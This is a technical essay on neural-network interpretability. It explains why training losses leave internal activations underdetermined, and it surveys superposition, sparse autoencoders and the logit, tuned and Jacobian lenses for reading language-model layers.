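The theorem assumes that the distributions are exactly equal, but real models only approximate the distribution of text. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) constructs pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close in KL divergence but whose last activations are far from linearly related. In these models, each input has one label that is much more probable than the rest. The activations for each label form a cluster, and the second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. The rearrangement changes which wrong labels rank second or third, but as the models become more confident, those labels have so little probability that they barely affect the loss.

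In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found that some image classifiers with similarly good performance on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, had quite different last activations. The differences are probably less extreme for models trained on text, because a prompt often has several plausible continuations and their relative probabilities affect the loss. Wider networks also had more similar activations in experiments on artificial data, so the activations of large models may differ less than the worst case suggests.

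None of these theorems applies to earlier layers, where later layers can undo even a nonlinear change in how information is encoded. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2 and measured how closely linear maps could align one model's activations with another's. The alignment was much closer at the last layer than at the three earlier layers they tested. But the four models have different depths, so it is unclear which earlier layers correspond, and that could account for some of the gap.

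Even at the last layer, a linear map can mix all the entries together, so the theorem does not give individual entries a meaning. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a related limit for methods that learn from unlabelled data. These methods try to represent each factor behind a set of pictures, such as an object's size or colour, with its own entry.

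A simple case shows why this can fail. Let size z₁ and colour z₂ be independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define two new variables:

s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and t = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent and standard normal. A program that draws pictures from s and t could first convert them back to z₁ and z₂ and so produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. Someone who had only the pictures could not tell whether the underlying factors were size and colour or two mixtures of them. Locatello and colleagues prove that such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just normal ones. They conclude that recovering the factors without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

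The assumptions could still hold in practice, so the team also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The team found no reliable way to pick the good models without the true labels.

Roeder's theorem compares two trained models with each other, so it doesn't contradict this result. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this comparison from the usual question in identifiability theory, which is whether a learned representation matches the factors that generated the data. For example, two models' representations could agree perfectly even if both mix size with colour.

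### What reduces the freedom

A rotation leaves the dot products between activations unchanged, but other changes that preserve a network's function can alter them. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that equivalent networks can therefore differ in which inputs they represent as similar. In the exclusive-or network, the activation for the input (1, 1) has a dot product of 2 with the activations for both (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding a third hidden unit that equals ten times the first input, with an output weight of zero, leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the dot product with the activation for (1, 0) to 102, while the other stays at 2.

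Wider networks have more room to change their internal activations without changing the function they compute. Theiss and colleagues prove that if a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is wide enough and there are few enough test inputs, the similarities between its activations for different inputs can correlate almost perfectly with any chosen pattern, or with its opposite, while the function stays the same. They also trained two-unit networks on exclusive-or from random starting weights and found six distinct solutions in two families. The two families computed different functions that agreed on the task, and their patterns of similarity were almost uncorrelated.

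Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, removes some of this freedom. The idle third unit adds 10² = 100 to that sum and contributes nothing to the output, so the penalty pushes its weight towards zero. The penalty also determines a unit's scale. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1/4 gives the same output as one with both weights equal to 1, but the penalty favors the second because its squared weights sum to 2 rather than about 16.06.

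Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the networks with the smallest weights for a given function share one pattern of similarities, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. The conditions hold for all six of their exclusive-or solutions. But the theorem concerns the exact minimum in networks with one hidden layer, and ordinary training of a deep network may not reach that minimum. Weight decay also cannot single out one rotation of the residual stream, because rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries.

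The optimizer can favour particular coordinates. A layer has a privileged basis when something about the network or its training makes the individual coordinates special. ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis because it acts on each unit separately. The residual stream should have none, but in the model Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had outlying values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates.

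To find the cause, they first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned as well as before, but the outliers now appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, and the stream itself had none. This left Adam, the usual optimizer, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the step for each weight using that weight's past gradients, so the result depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a way to see this. With plain gradient descent, rotating a network's parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterward gives the same model as training without the rotation. With Adam, it gives a different one.

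At least some of the outliers have a function that researchers can identify. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, traced those in the last layer to a simple heuristic of always predicting common words. When common words don't fit the context, the other coordinates counteract the outliers. But Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so another training run could presumably put the same function in a different one.

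Sparsity, a preference for activations with few non-zero entries, also favours the axes. The activations (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) have the same length, and a rotation turns one into the other. The absolute values of their entries sum to 2 and 2.83, so a penalty on that sum favours the first. But (0, 2) gets the same penalty as (2, 0), so the penalty does not determine which feature goes with which axis. Weight decay and Adam have the same limitation, since neither specifies what an activation should represent.

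### More features than dimensions

Networks often seem to use superposition, which makes their activations harder to read than if each feature had its own unit. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as a layer representing more features than it has neurons, which is possible when only a few features are active at a time.

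Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer can take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and apply ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active together, the layer reads each at half strength. If all three are active, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when none are active. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together.

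It also makes single coordinates ambiguous. A value of −0.5 in the first coordinate could come from the second feature or the third. Researchers call such a coordinate polysemantic, meaning it represents several concepts.

Recovering the features from an activation means finding three unknowns from two numbers, which has no unique answer without a further assumption. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks, assume that few features are active at once. They learn a long list of directions and reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. A language model then reads the texts in which a direction is active and writes an explanation of what the direction represents. Separate tests score how well the explanation predicts where the direction is active.

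Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score shows that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. They fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. A random network has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on the text it receives, so the autoencoder can find patterns in them. But most features in the random models responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens.

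This supports an argument from researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that decomposing activations finds features of the activations and not necessarily features of the model. The earlier example of a network that ignores a curve in its data comes from this argument. In another example, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder would describe each object with one feature, such as "blue square", because that is fewer than the two in the model's own description, "blue" and "square". Each feature would be easy to understand, but none would match the features the later layers use.

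In another example, a layer of ten ReLU units together approximates x². The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that gives x². The other nine directions are by-products, which can be seen from the next layer's weights but not from the activations. The researchers therefore recommend methods that use the weights or several layers at once.

One commenter replied that the weights are not enough either. You could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, but you couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were. It seems right that an interpretation needs both, since the weights show which directions the model uses and the data show what those directions respond to.

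### Why naming a part does not give it a meaning

Building a network from parts with intended roles does not guarantee that the trained network will use them that way. The optimizer uses the parts in any way that lowers the loss, as with the chemistry simulator that ends up running a computer. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* also gives the real example of the LSTM, a 1997 network with "memory cells" for storing information over time. Its designers warned that early in training the network could reduce its error without storing anything, and would then tend to use the cells as constant offsets. Seventeen years later, other researchers removed about half of the LSTM's mechanisms and got a network that works about as well. The post cites this as a hint that LSTMs may not work for the reasons their designers had in mind.

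More recently, according to the same post, Anthropic researchers designed a new activation function to encourage each neuron to represent one concept. It did not succeed, and they moved on to sparse autoencoders.

The post's counterexample is the convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. Its designers wanted it to recognize an object wherever the object appears, and no choice of weights can make it treat one position differently from another. This constraint successfully controls how the network handles position, but it does not give any particular activation a meaning such as "cat".

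The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues more generally, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, that labelling a variable "tree" doesn't make it represent trees. This applies even to causal diagrams, which many people regard as easy to interpret. In a standard example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't use these words, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect someone's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If you replaced the labels with random strings, you would have to work out what each variable stood for, just as you would with a neuron.

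A commenter agreed with the point but thought the title went too far, because a model with five unlabelled parts is easier to understand than one with 5,000. A model with a trillion parts, though, would hardly be easier to understand than one with a quadrillion.

Wentworth's argument is weaker for a variable that training compares with labelled examples, such as a "rain" variable scored against rainfall measurements. It is strongest for variables without such examples, which include nearly all the activations in an ordinary language model.

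### Undetermined activations can still be informative

Activations can have a clear meaning in one network, as in the family-tree network, even though the loss does not determine that meaning. Changing the code also does not lose information. In the two-matrix example, the activation (1, 3) contains all the information that (2, 1) does.

Large-scale experiments on language models suggest that undetermined activations are informative. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the activations from each layer of several models as summaries of texts, and tested them on 32 tasks such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison gives the intermediate layers some advantage, because the best of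 many layers was picked after seeing the scores. Still, the layers furthest from direct supervision clearly contained useful information about the texts.

The middle layers can't contain more information about a prompt than the prompt itself does, so these scores measure how easily a simple method can extract that information. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialized in predicting the next token. A text's topic or sentiment may matter only indirectly for that prediction, and may be harder to extract from the last layer.

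None of the tasks required two models to use the same code. In a classification task, researchers fit a classifier to one layer of one model, and it learns what to look for from labelled examples. In a grouping task, they compare activations from the same layer. Either approach would still work if someone rotated the model's residual stream, provided that all the activations came from the rotated model.

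In four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested, the middle layers had no advantage, and accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The middle layers did best only in AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of sequential prediction gives the middle layers their advantage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they report the same advantage for BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

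## The logit lens: reading activations with the model's own output layer

Skean and colleagues had to fit a classifier to each layer before they could read a topic or a sentiment from it. The logit lens needs no fitting. It takes the residual stream partway through the model and treats it as the finished vector, using the final normalization and the unembedding that the model already has:

lens_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(x_l))

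All the residual-stream vectors in a model have the same number of entries, so this multiplication works at any layer. The model's real output depends on x_l plus everything that the remaining layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the lens as setting those additions to zero.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

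The method comes from a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to the largest GPT-2, a model with 48 layers and 1,600 entries in its residual stream. The post tested it on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess in some layers was "million". The model finally predicted a comma, though the correct word was "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually already among the top candidates.

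The stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token, but after a single layer, the readings already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a more gradual change from the current token to the next. The input token almost never came first, but it often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, well above the bottom.

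The lens can miss a lot, as one of the examples shows. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the last few layers. Until then, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form that did not lead the lens to rank it highly at that position.

Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, found a similar progression in a 12-layer GPT-2 that answered questions from several documents. The correct token typically first ranked highest in the middle or later layers. The model converged on that token in later layers when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt.

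### A prediction as a sum of contributions

These results are surprising because the loss leaves hidden layers so much freedom. As nostalgebraist pointed out, each layer could rotate the vector without changing the model's function, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

Residual connections make this less likely. A layer adds to the residual stream, so what earlier layers wrote stays there unless a later layer cancels it. To rotate the stream, a layer would have to subtract the old vector and add the rotated one.

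Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. If u_i is the row of W_U for token i, then, leaving normalization aside,

z_i = u_i·x_0 + u_i·f_1 + u_i·f_2 + … + u_i·f_L

Suppose a toy model has three layers, two entries in its stream and two tokens, "all" and "the". Their rows in W_U are (1, 2) and (2, 0).

| Source | Vector added | Added to logit of "all" | Added to logit of "the" | Totals so far | Lens probability of "all" |
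|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.27 |
| Layer 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 3 | 0.08 |
| Layer 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | −1 | 2 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 3 and 2 | 0.73 |

The logit lens computes the totals at each depth. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes direct logit attribution, which measures one layer's contribution alone, such as the 1.5 that layer 2 adds to "all".

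Normalization changes these numbers but not the order of the tokens. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the final vector, (1, 1), the root mean square is 1, so the logits stay at 3 and 2. For the embedding it is about 0.71, so the logits rise from 1 and 2 to 1.41 and 2.83, and the probability of "all" falls from 0.27 to 0.20.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used such sums to study three families of models that take images as well as text. It tracked the gap between the correct token's score and its competitors' scores. Multi-layer perceptrons accounted for 47.6% to 82.1% of the gap's growth at its peak, depending on the family.

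A layer's direct contribution is only part of its effect, because later layers respond to what it wrote. In the table, layer 2 might lower "the" only because layer 1 raised it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some neurons and attention heads seem to erase what earlier layers wrote.

The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that additivity alone gives no reason to trust the lens. When x_l changes, what later layers add also changes, nonlinearly. Even a network without residual connections can be written as a sum over its layers, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the others, but that gives no reason to expect readable predictions in its early layers. The note suggests that the lens may work because of optimization, since residual connections probably make some functions easier to learn.

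### How the gradient favours the output's code

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out how the training signal travels through residual connections. The derivative of the loss with respect to the stream at layer l has two parts:

∂loss/∂x_l = ∂loss/∂x_L + (terms that pass through the layers after l)

The part ∂loss/∂x_L is the same for every layer. In a language model it equals W_Uᵀ(p − y), again leaving normalization aside. In the earlier example, where "all" followed "So long and thanks for", this is

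−.56 u_all + .33 u_the + .15 u_your + .08 u_that

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so this part of the signal trains each layer to add more of the row for "all" and less of the other three rows. Layer 5 and layer 40 receive the same vector, made up entirely of rows of W_U, so it pushes both towards the code the output layer uses.

The terms that pass through later layers instead reinforce whatever those layers can use, however it is encoded. Only the direct part acts on the last layer, while an early layer in a deep model is also affected through the dozens of layers after it. This would explain why lens readings tend to improve with depth, although the formula doesn't show how large the two parts are in practice.

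The direct path matters for training. When He and colleagues halved the stream's values at every block of a 110-layer image classifier, training either failed or ended with a test error of 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the normal network.

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derived the same weighted sum of token rows and then applied the logit lens to the gradients. For a small GPT-2, they computed the gradient that would make "Paris" the answer to "Obama grew up in". In most layers, it decoded to "Paris" or something related, such as "Macron". Some results in the lower layers were harder to explain.

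They also tried editing a model without computing a gradient. They added a multiple of the new answer's row in the output layer to a single matrix in the middle of GPT-2 XL, in a way designed to take effect on the chosen prompt. This changed the answer to that prompt about as reliably as the leading editing methods, though it carried over to paraphrases less well than one of them, ROME. A layer far from the output can therefore use the output layer's representation of a token to produce the intended answer.

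Weight decay may also help, according to nostalgebraist. Changing a value by 1 in a single layer might take a weight of 1, which adds a penalty of 1² = 1. Spreading the change over ten layers takes ten weights of 0.1, which add a total penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The penalty is therefore smaller for many small changes than for a sudden switch to a different code.

### Iterative inference

If every layer nudges the stream towards a better prediction, the model is doing something like gradient descent on its own activations. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made this idea precise. When the layers' additions are small,

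loss(x_L) ≈ loss(x_l) + Σ_k f_k · g_k

Here loss(x_l) is the logit lens loss at layer l, computed by applying the output layer to the stream at that layer. The sum runs over the later layers, and g_k is the gradient of this loss at the point where layer k makes its addition. Training lowers the final loss partly by making these products negative, so that each addition moves the stream in a direction that lowers the loss.

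Jastrzębski and colleagues found negative products throughout several image classifiers, especially in the later blocks. In some of these networks, the first few blocks changed the stream by up to twice its length. Removing one of these early blocks could ruin the network's accuracy, while removing most of the later blocks had little effect. The early blocks seem to build a representation and the later ones seem to refine it.

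Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on the language model Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the addition pointed downhill at least 95% of the time, but its cosine with the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but it means at most 0.25% of an addition's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 99.75% may include information that later layers need, and this argument doesn't imply that such information is in the output's code.

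Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe the process as guessing and then refining. Using a fitted version of the lens on Pythia 6.9B, they found that the top token at the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early guesses. Some of the guessing may come from the lens, because a lens fitted to imitate the final output will predict common tokens when it can't extract anything better.

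Their evidence for a later stage of refinement does not depend on a lens. They took an activation from a question about sentiment and inserted it while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they inserted the activation in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later layers.

### Whether shared embeddings explain it

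GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, a design called weight tying, so the residual stream begins and ends in the same code. This may help explain why the lens works, but it is probably not a full explanation, because the stream initially encodes the current token and must encode the next one by the output.

In a tied model, the direct path from embedding to output gives token i after token j a score of u_i·u_j, which is also the score of j after i. Apart from normalization, this path can't favour "Obama" after "Barack" without equally favouring "Barack" after "Obama". The highest score will usually go to the current token. Some layer has to transform the embedding before the model can make sensible predictions, which may be why the input token disappeared so quickly from the logit lens readings of GPT-2.

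Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. The tied matrix was more similar to the untied model's output matrix (an average cosine similarity of 0.72 after alignment) than to its input matrix (0.53). When they trained a tied model from scratch, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix early in training came from the output side. So when a model uses one matrix for both input and output, the output role largely determines how that matrix represents tokens.

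The early layers of the tied model were nevertheless harder to read. Even after Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear reader to the activations at the input layer, its predictions differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits, compared with 7.0 for the untied model. The comparison uses one training run of each kind, with different versions of the training data, but two other pairs of models showed the same pattern. Tying is therefore not enough to make the logit lens work, and the lens also works badly on GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is tied.

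### Where the lens fails

On GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that also applied the model's last layer. The lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token in more than half the layers was often the current input token. In a model with tied input and output embeddings, this would happen if the residual stream still consisted mostly of the token's own embedding.

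Later models vary just as much. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that lens readings from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni matched the expected token 40% of the time. For Kimi-Audio, the figure was zero until layer 19, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the lens's failure at middle layers well documented. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers, partly because training does not prepare earlier activations for the unembedding.

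The lens's readings can also be biased even when they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text and compared it with the average from the model's final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

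Such a bias can arise when later layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt. If those layers always lower some token's logit by 3, the lens will overestimate that logit on every prompt when applied before them. Someone who saw the token's probability fall from layer to layer might think the model was responding to evidence against it, when the model was only applying a constant correction. Belrose and colleagues also found that the statistics of the residual stream drift gradually with depth and often change sharply at the last layer.

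When the logit lens gives the wrong answer at a layer, that layer may still contain the right answer, encoded differently from the output. In the toy model, suppose the stream before the last layer were (−1, −1) and the last layer added (2, 2). The final vector would still be (1, 1), with logits of 3 for "all" and 2 for "the". One layer earlier, the lens would give −3 and −2 and rank "the" first. The earlier vector already contains the right answer with its sign reversed, so a probe fitted to that layer could read it.

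In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they had Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B navigate small mazes. At each layer, they measured how much probability the logit lens gave to words about direction. This probability was flat across nearly all layers, so it didn't show where the model represented its next move. Yet probes on layer 27 could predict the move the model would choose if made to answer at that point. A linear probe was right about 50% of the time and a more flexible one 62%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers had used another lens to select promising positions in the text for these tests. At random positions, the figures were 35% and 40%.

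Kongmanee notes that probes often succeed too easily on simple tasks because activations have so many dimensions. The logit lens has no fitted weights, so it can't learn the task itself, and in that respect its success is better evidence than a probe's. If it ranks the right token first, the activation is already close to the form that the output layer reads.

Even when the lens gives a readable result, that doesn't show the model uses it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore pairs lens readings with experiments that alter the activations. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. No single word may exist for some of that information.

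### A partial meaning

The logit lens suggests that the loss gives meaning to some internal activations as well as to outputs. In GPT-2, activations from the middle layers onward can often be read as rough predictions of the next token, although no training target specified them. They get this meaning from the output, because the residual sum carries their contents forward to it and the gradient returns along the same path.

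Training doesn't force earlier activations to use the output layer's encoding, because a model that reversed the sign of its residual stream before the last layer could have exactly the same loss. The residual connections and the optimizer make this encoding likely near the top of the network, but only the last activation is guaranteed to use it. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are both transformers trained to predict the next token, but the lens works from around the middle of GPT-2 and only in the late layers of GPT-Neo. Researchers therefore have to check how far down the encoding extends in each model.

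## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens: readers fitted to each layer

The logit lens fails when a layer encodes information differently from the output layer. Researchers can correct for this by fitting a separate translation to each layer and then applying the output layer as before. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both work this way, but their methods for fitting the translation differ, so their readings mean different things.

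### Translating each layer into the output's code

Drift across layers means that one model represents the same feature differently at different depths. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for it. Before the usual final steps, the lens applies an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

tuned_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l x_l + b_l))

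The vector b_l accounts for whatever the later layers add on every prompt, and the matrix A_l accounts for changes in how they represent information. For example, if the last layer always reverses the sign of the residual stream, turning (−1, −1) into (1, 1), the lens can learn to multiply by −1 before decoding.

To fit the lens, Belrose and colleagues leave the model's weights fixed and choose A_l and b_l to minimize

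average of KL(p_final ‖ tuned_l)

over a sample of text, where p_final is the model's own output distribution. The matrix starts as the identity, so the lens starts out as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translations for one model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model tested. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a lower value means better predictions. The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens, and it gave sensible predictions in the layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B where the logit lens gave none. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports a similar gain from a fitted map, which raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%.

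The code seems to change gradually from layer to layer. A translation fitted to one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only slightly higher loss. The loss rose most when the translation was used on a layer whose activations had very different statistics from those of the layer it was fitted to.

Belrose and colleagues also studied drift, the change in how a model represents a feature as training updates its weights. They fitted a lens to LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made by training LLaMA further. On general text, this lens's readings were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. On conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses. The further training apparently left the way the model represents features mostly unchanged, though heavier training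 might change it more.

### A forecast of the final output

The claim about training also applies to the tuned lens, because the lens is trained directly to predict the model's final distribution.

Suppose the same activation occurs equally often in two kinds of context. The model ends up giving "red" a probability of 90% in one and 30% in the other, because later attention layers bring in different information from elsewhere in the text. The lens receives the same vector both times, so it must output the same probability. Its loss is lowest at the average, 60%, for the same reason that true frequencies are the best predictions under cross-entropy. A reading of 60% from an ideal lens therefore means that the model will, on average, end up giving "red" a probability of 60%. An affine map can only approximate the ideal lens, but training pushes its output towards this average.

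In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that asked for the colour of Mars without naming the planet. From 38% of the model's depth onwards, the tuned lens ranked "red" first. The Jacobian lens instead showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The researchers say the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output, so when it ranks "red" first at a layer, that doesn't mean the layer represents "red".

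Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's own output so that the lens would have no incentive to learn things the model hasn't learned. The loss still rewards the lens for doing some of the later layers' work itself. For example, an activation might contain one sign that the answer will be a colour and another that the planet is Mars. The lens can use the first sign to raise the scores of all colour words and the second to raise "red" above the other colours. Added together, these put "red" on top, even if the model itself connects Mars with red only several layers later.

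The opposite problem can occur in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant vector b_l. The lens's output was largely a good general-purpose guess that depended little on the activation. Such a guess is reasonable when the activation is hard to use for prediction, but a reader could mistake it for something the layer contains.

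### Causal tests, unusual inputs and probes

A lens can also make good forecasts from information that the model doesn't use. Suppose two entries of an activation, a and b, are always equal on ordinary text, and the later layers use only b. A lens that reads a, one that reads b and one that averages the two would all give the same forecasts, so they would have the same loss. But if we set a to zero, the first lens's forecast changes even though the model's output stays the same.

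Belrose and colleagues tested for this problem. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, then removed each direction from the model's activations by replacing the component along it with its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the components along the ten most important directions with values from another text. This changed the lens's predictions and the model's output in somewhat similar ways, and the similarity was greater in later layers.

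These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model uses, but they don't show that it labels that information correctly. If the Mars direction strongly affects "red" in both the lens and the model, the lens passes the tests even though it has turned "Mars" into "red".

How well a reading forecasts the model's final output also depends on the text used to fit the lens. Belrose and colleagues gave models multiple-choice tasks preceded by wrongly labelled examples. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's answers were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The early readings were therefore often correct but predicted the models' final answers poorly.

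*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found something similar with sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token from each. In several Qwen and Gemma models, tuned lens readings from early to middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the models' final outputs were. The lens was not trained on the true probabilities, so it couldn't have learned them from its labels. These cases show that a layer can contain a better answer than the model's output, and that a lens trained only to predict that output can sometimes recover the better answer.

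Researchers supply the labels used to train a probe, so its output estimates the label a person would assign. The risk that the probe itself computes the answer, instead of reading it from the network, is also greater than with a lens. For example, a probe with hidden units could learn exclusive-or from an activation that merely copies the two inputs. Its success would show that the activation contains the inputs, but not that the network had combined them.

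Belrose and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), who proposed control tasks to address this problem. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it from the model's activations. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. The more a probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds its accuracy on the control task, the stronger the evidence that the real property is easy to read from the activations, though the model may still not use that property.

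### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect the end of the network, so it doesn't require training a forecaster. This lens showed "halfway" and "done" while Claude counted to five.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual-stream vector per unit of change in one number of an earlier vector. Since the later layers are nonlinear, the matrix differs from prompt to prompt, and the lens uses the average:

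J_l = average of ∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_l(t)

The average runs over prompts, token positions t, and positions t′ that are the same as t or later. The lens then applies the output layer:

jlens_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l x_l))

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses in their tests.

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which keeps only the direct path along the residual connections. This is a fair approximation near the top of the model, where few layers remain to add indirect effects. An activation at position t can affect the output at a later position t′ only through attention, so the logit lens omits that effect entirely.

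The J-lens also corrects the reversed sign. A last layer that always turns x into −x by adding −2x has a Jacobian of −1 times the identity. Multiplying (−1, −1) by this Jacobian gives (1, 1), the correct final vector.

More generally, the J-lens isn't affected by the freedom to insert a matrix. Suppose someone re-encodes layer l with an invertible matrix M and adjusts the later layers to undo the change. The activation becomes M x_l, and by the chain rule the Jacobian becomes J_l M⁻¹. The reading uses their product:

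(J_l M⁻¹)(M x_l) = J_l x_l

In the Jacobian lens, a linear change to a layer's arbitrary code cancels out, so the output stays the same. An interpretation needs this property to hold across equivalent networks. A tuned lens can achieve it by being refitted, but the logit lens can't, because it always uses the same W_U. Nonlinear changes of code don't cancel, because a single averaged matrix can't undo them.

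The J-lens also doesn't give intermediate steps a strictly fixed meaning. One model might find the colour of the fourth planet by first identifying the planet as "Mars", while another with the same outputs might have memorized the answer. The J-lens could show "Mars" in the first model only, even though both would have the same loss. Its readings depend on how the later layers respond to an activation, and the loss leaves much of that undetermined.

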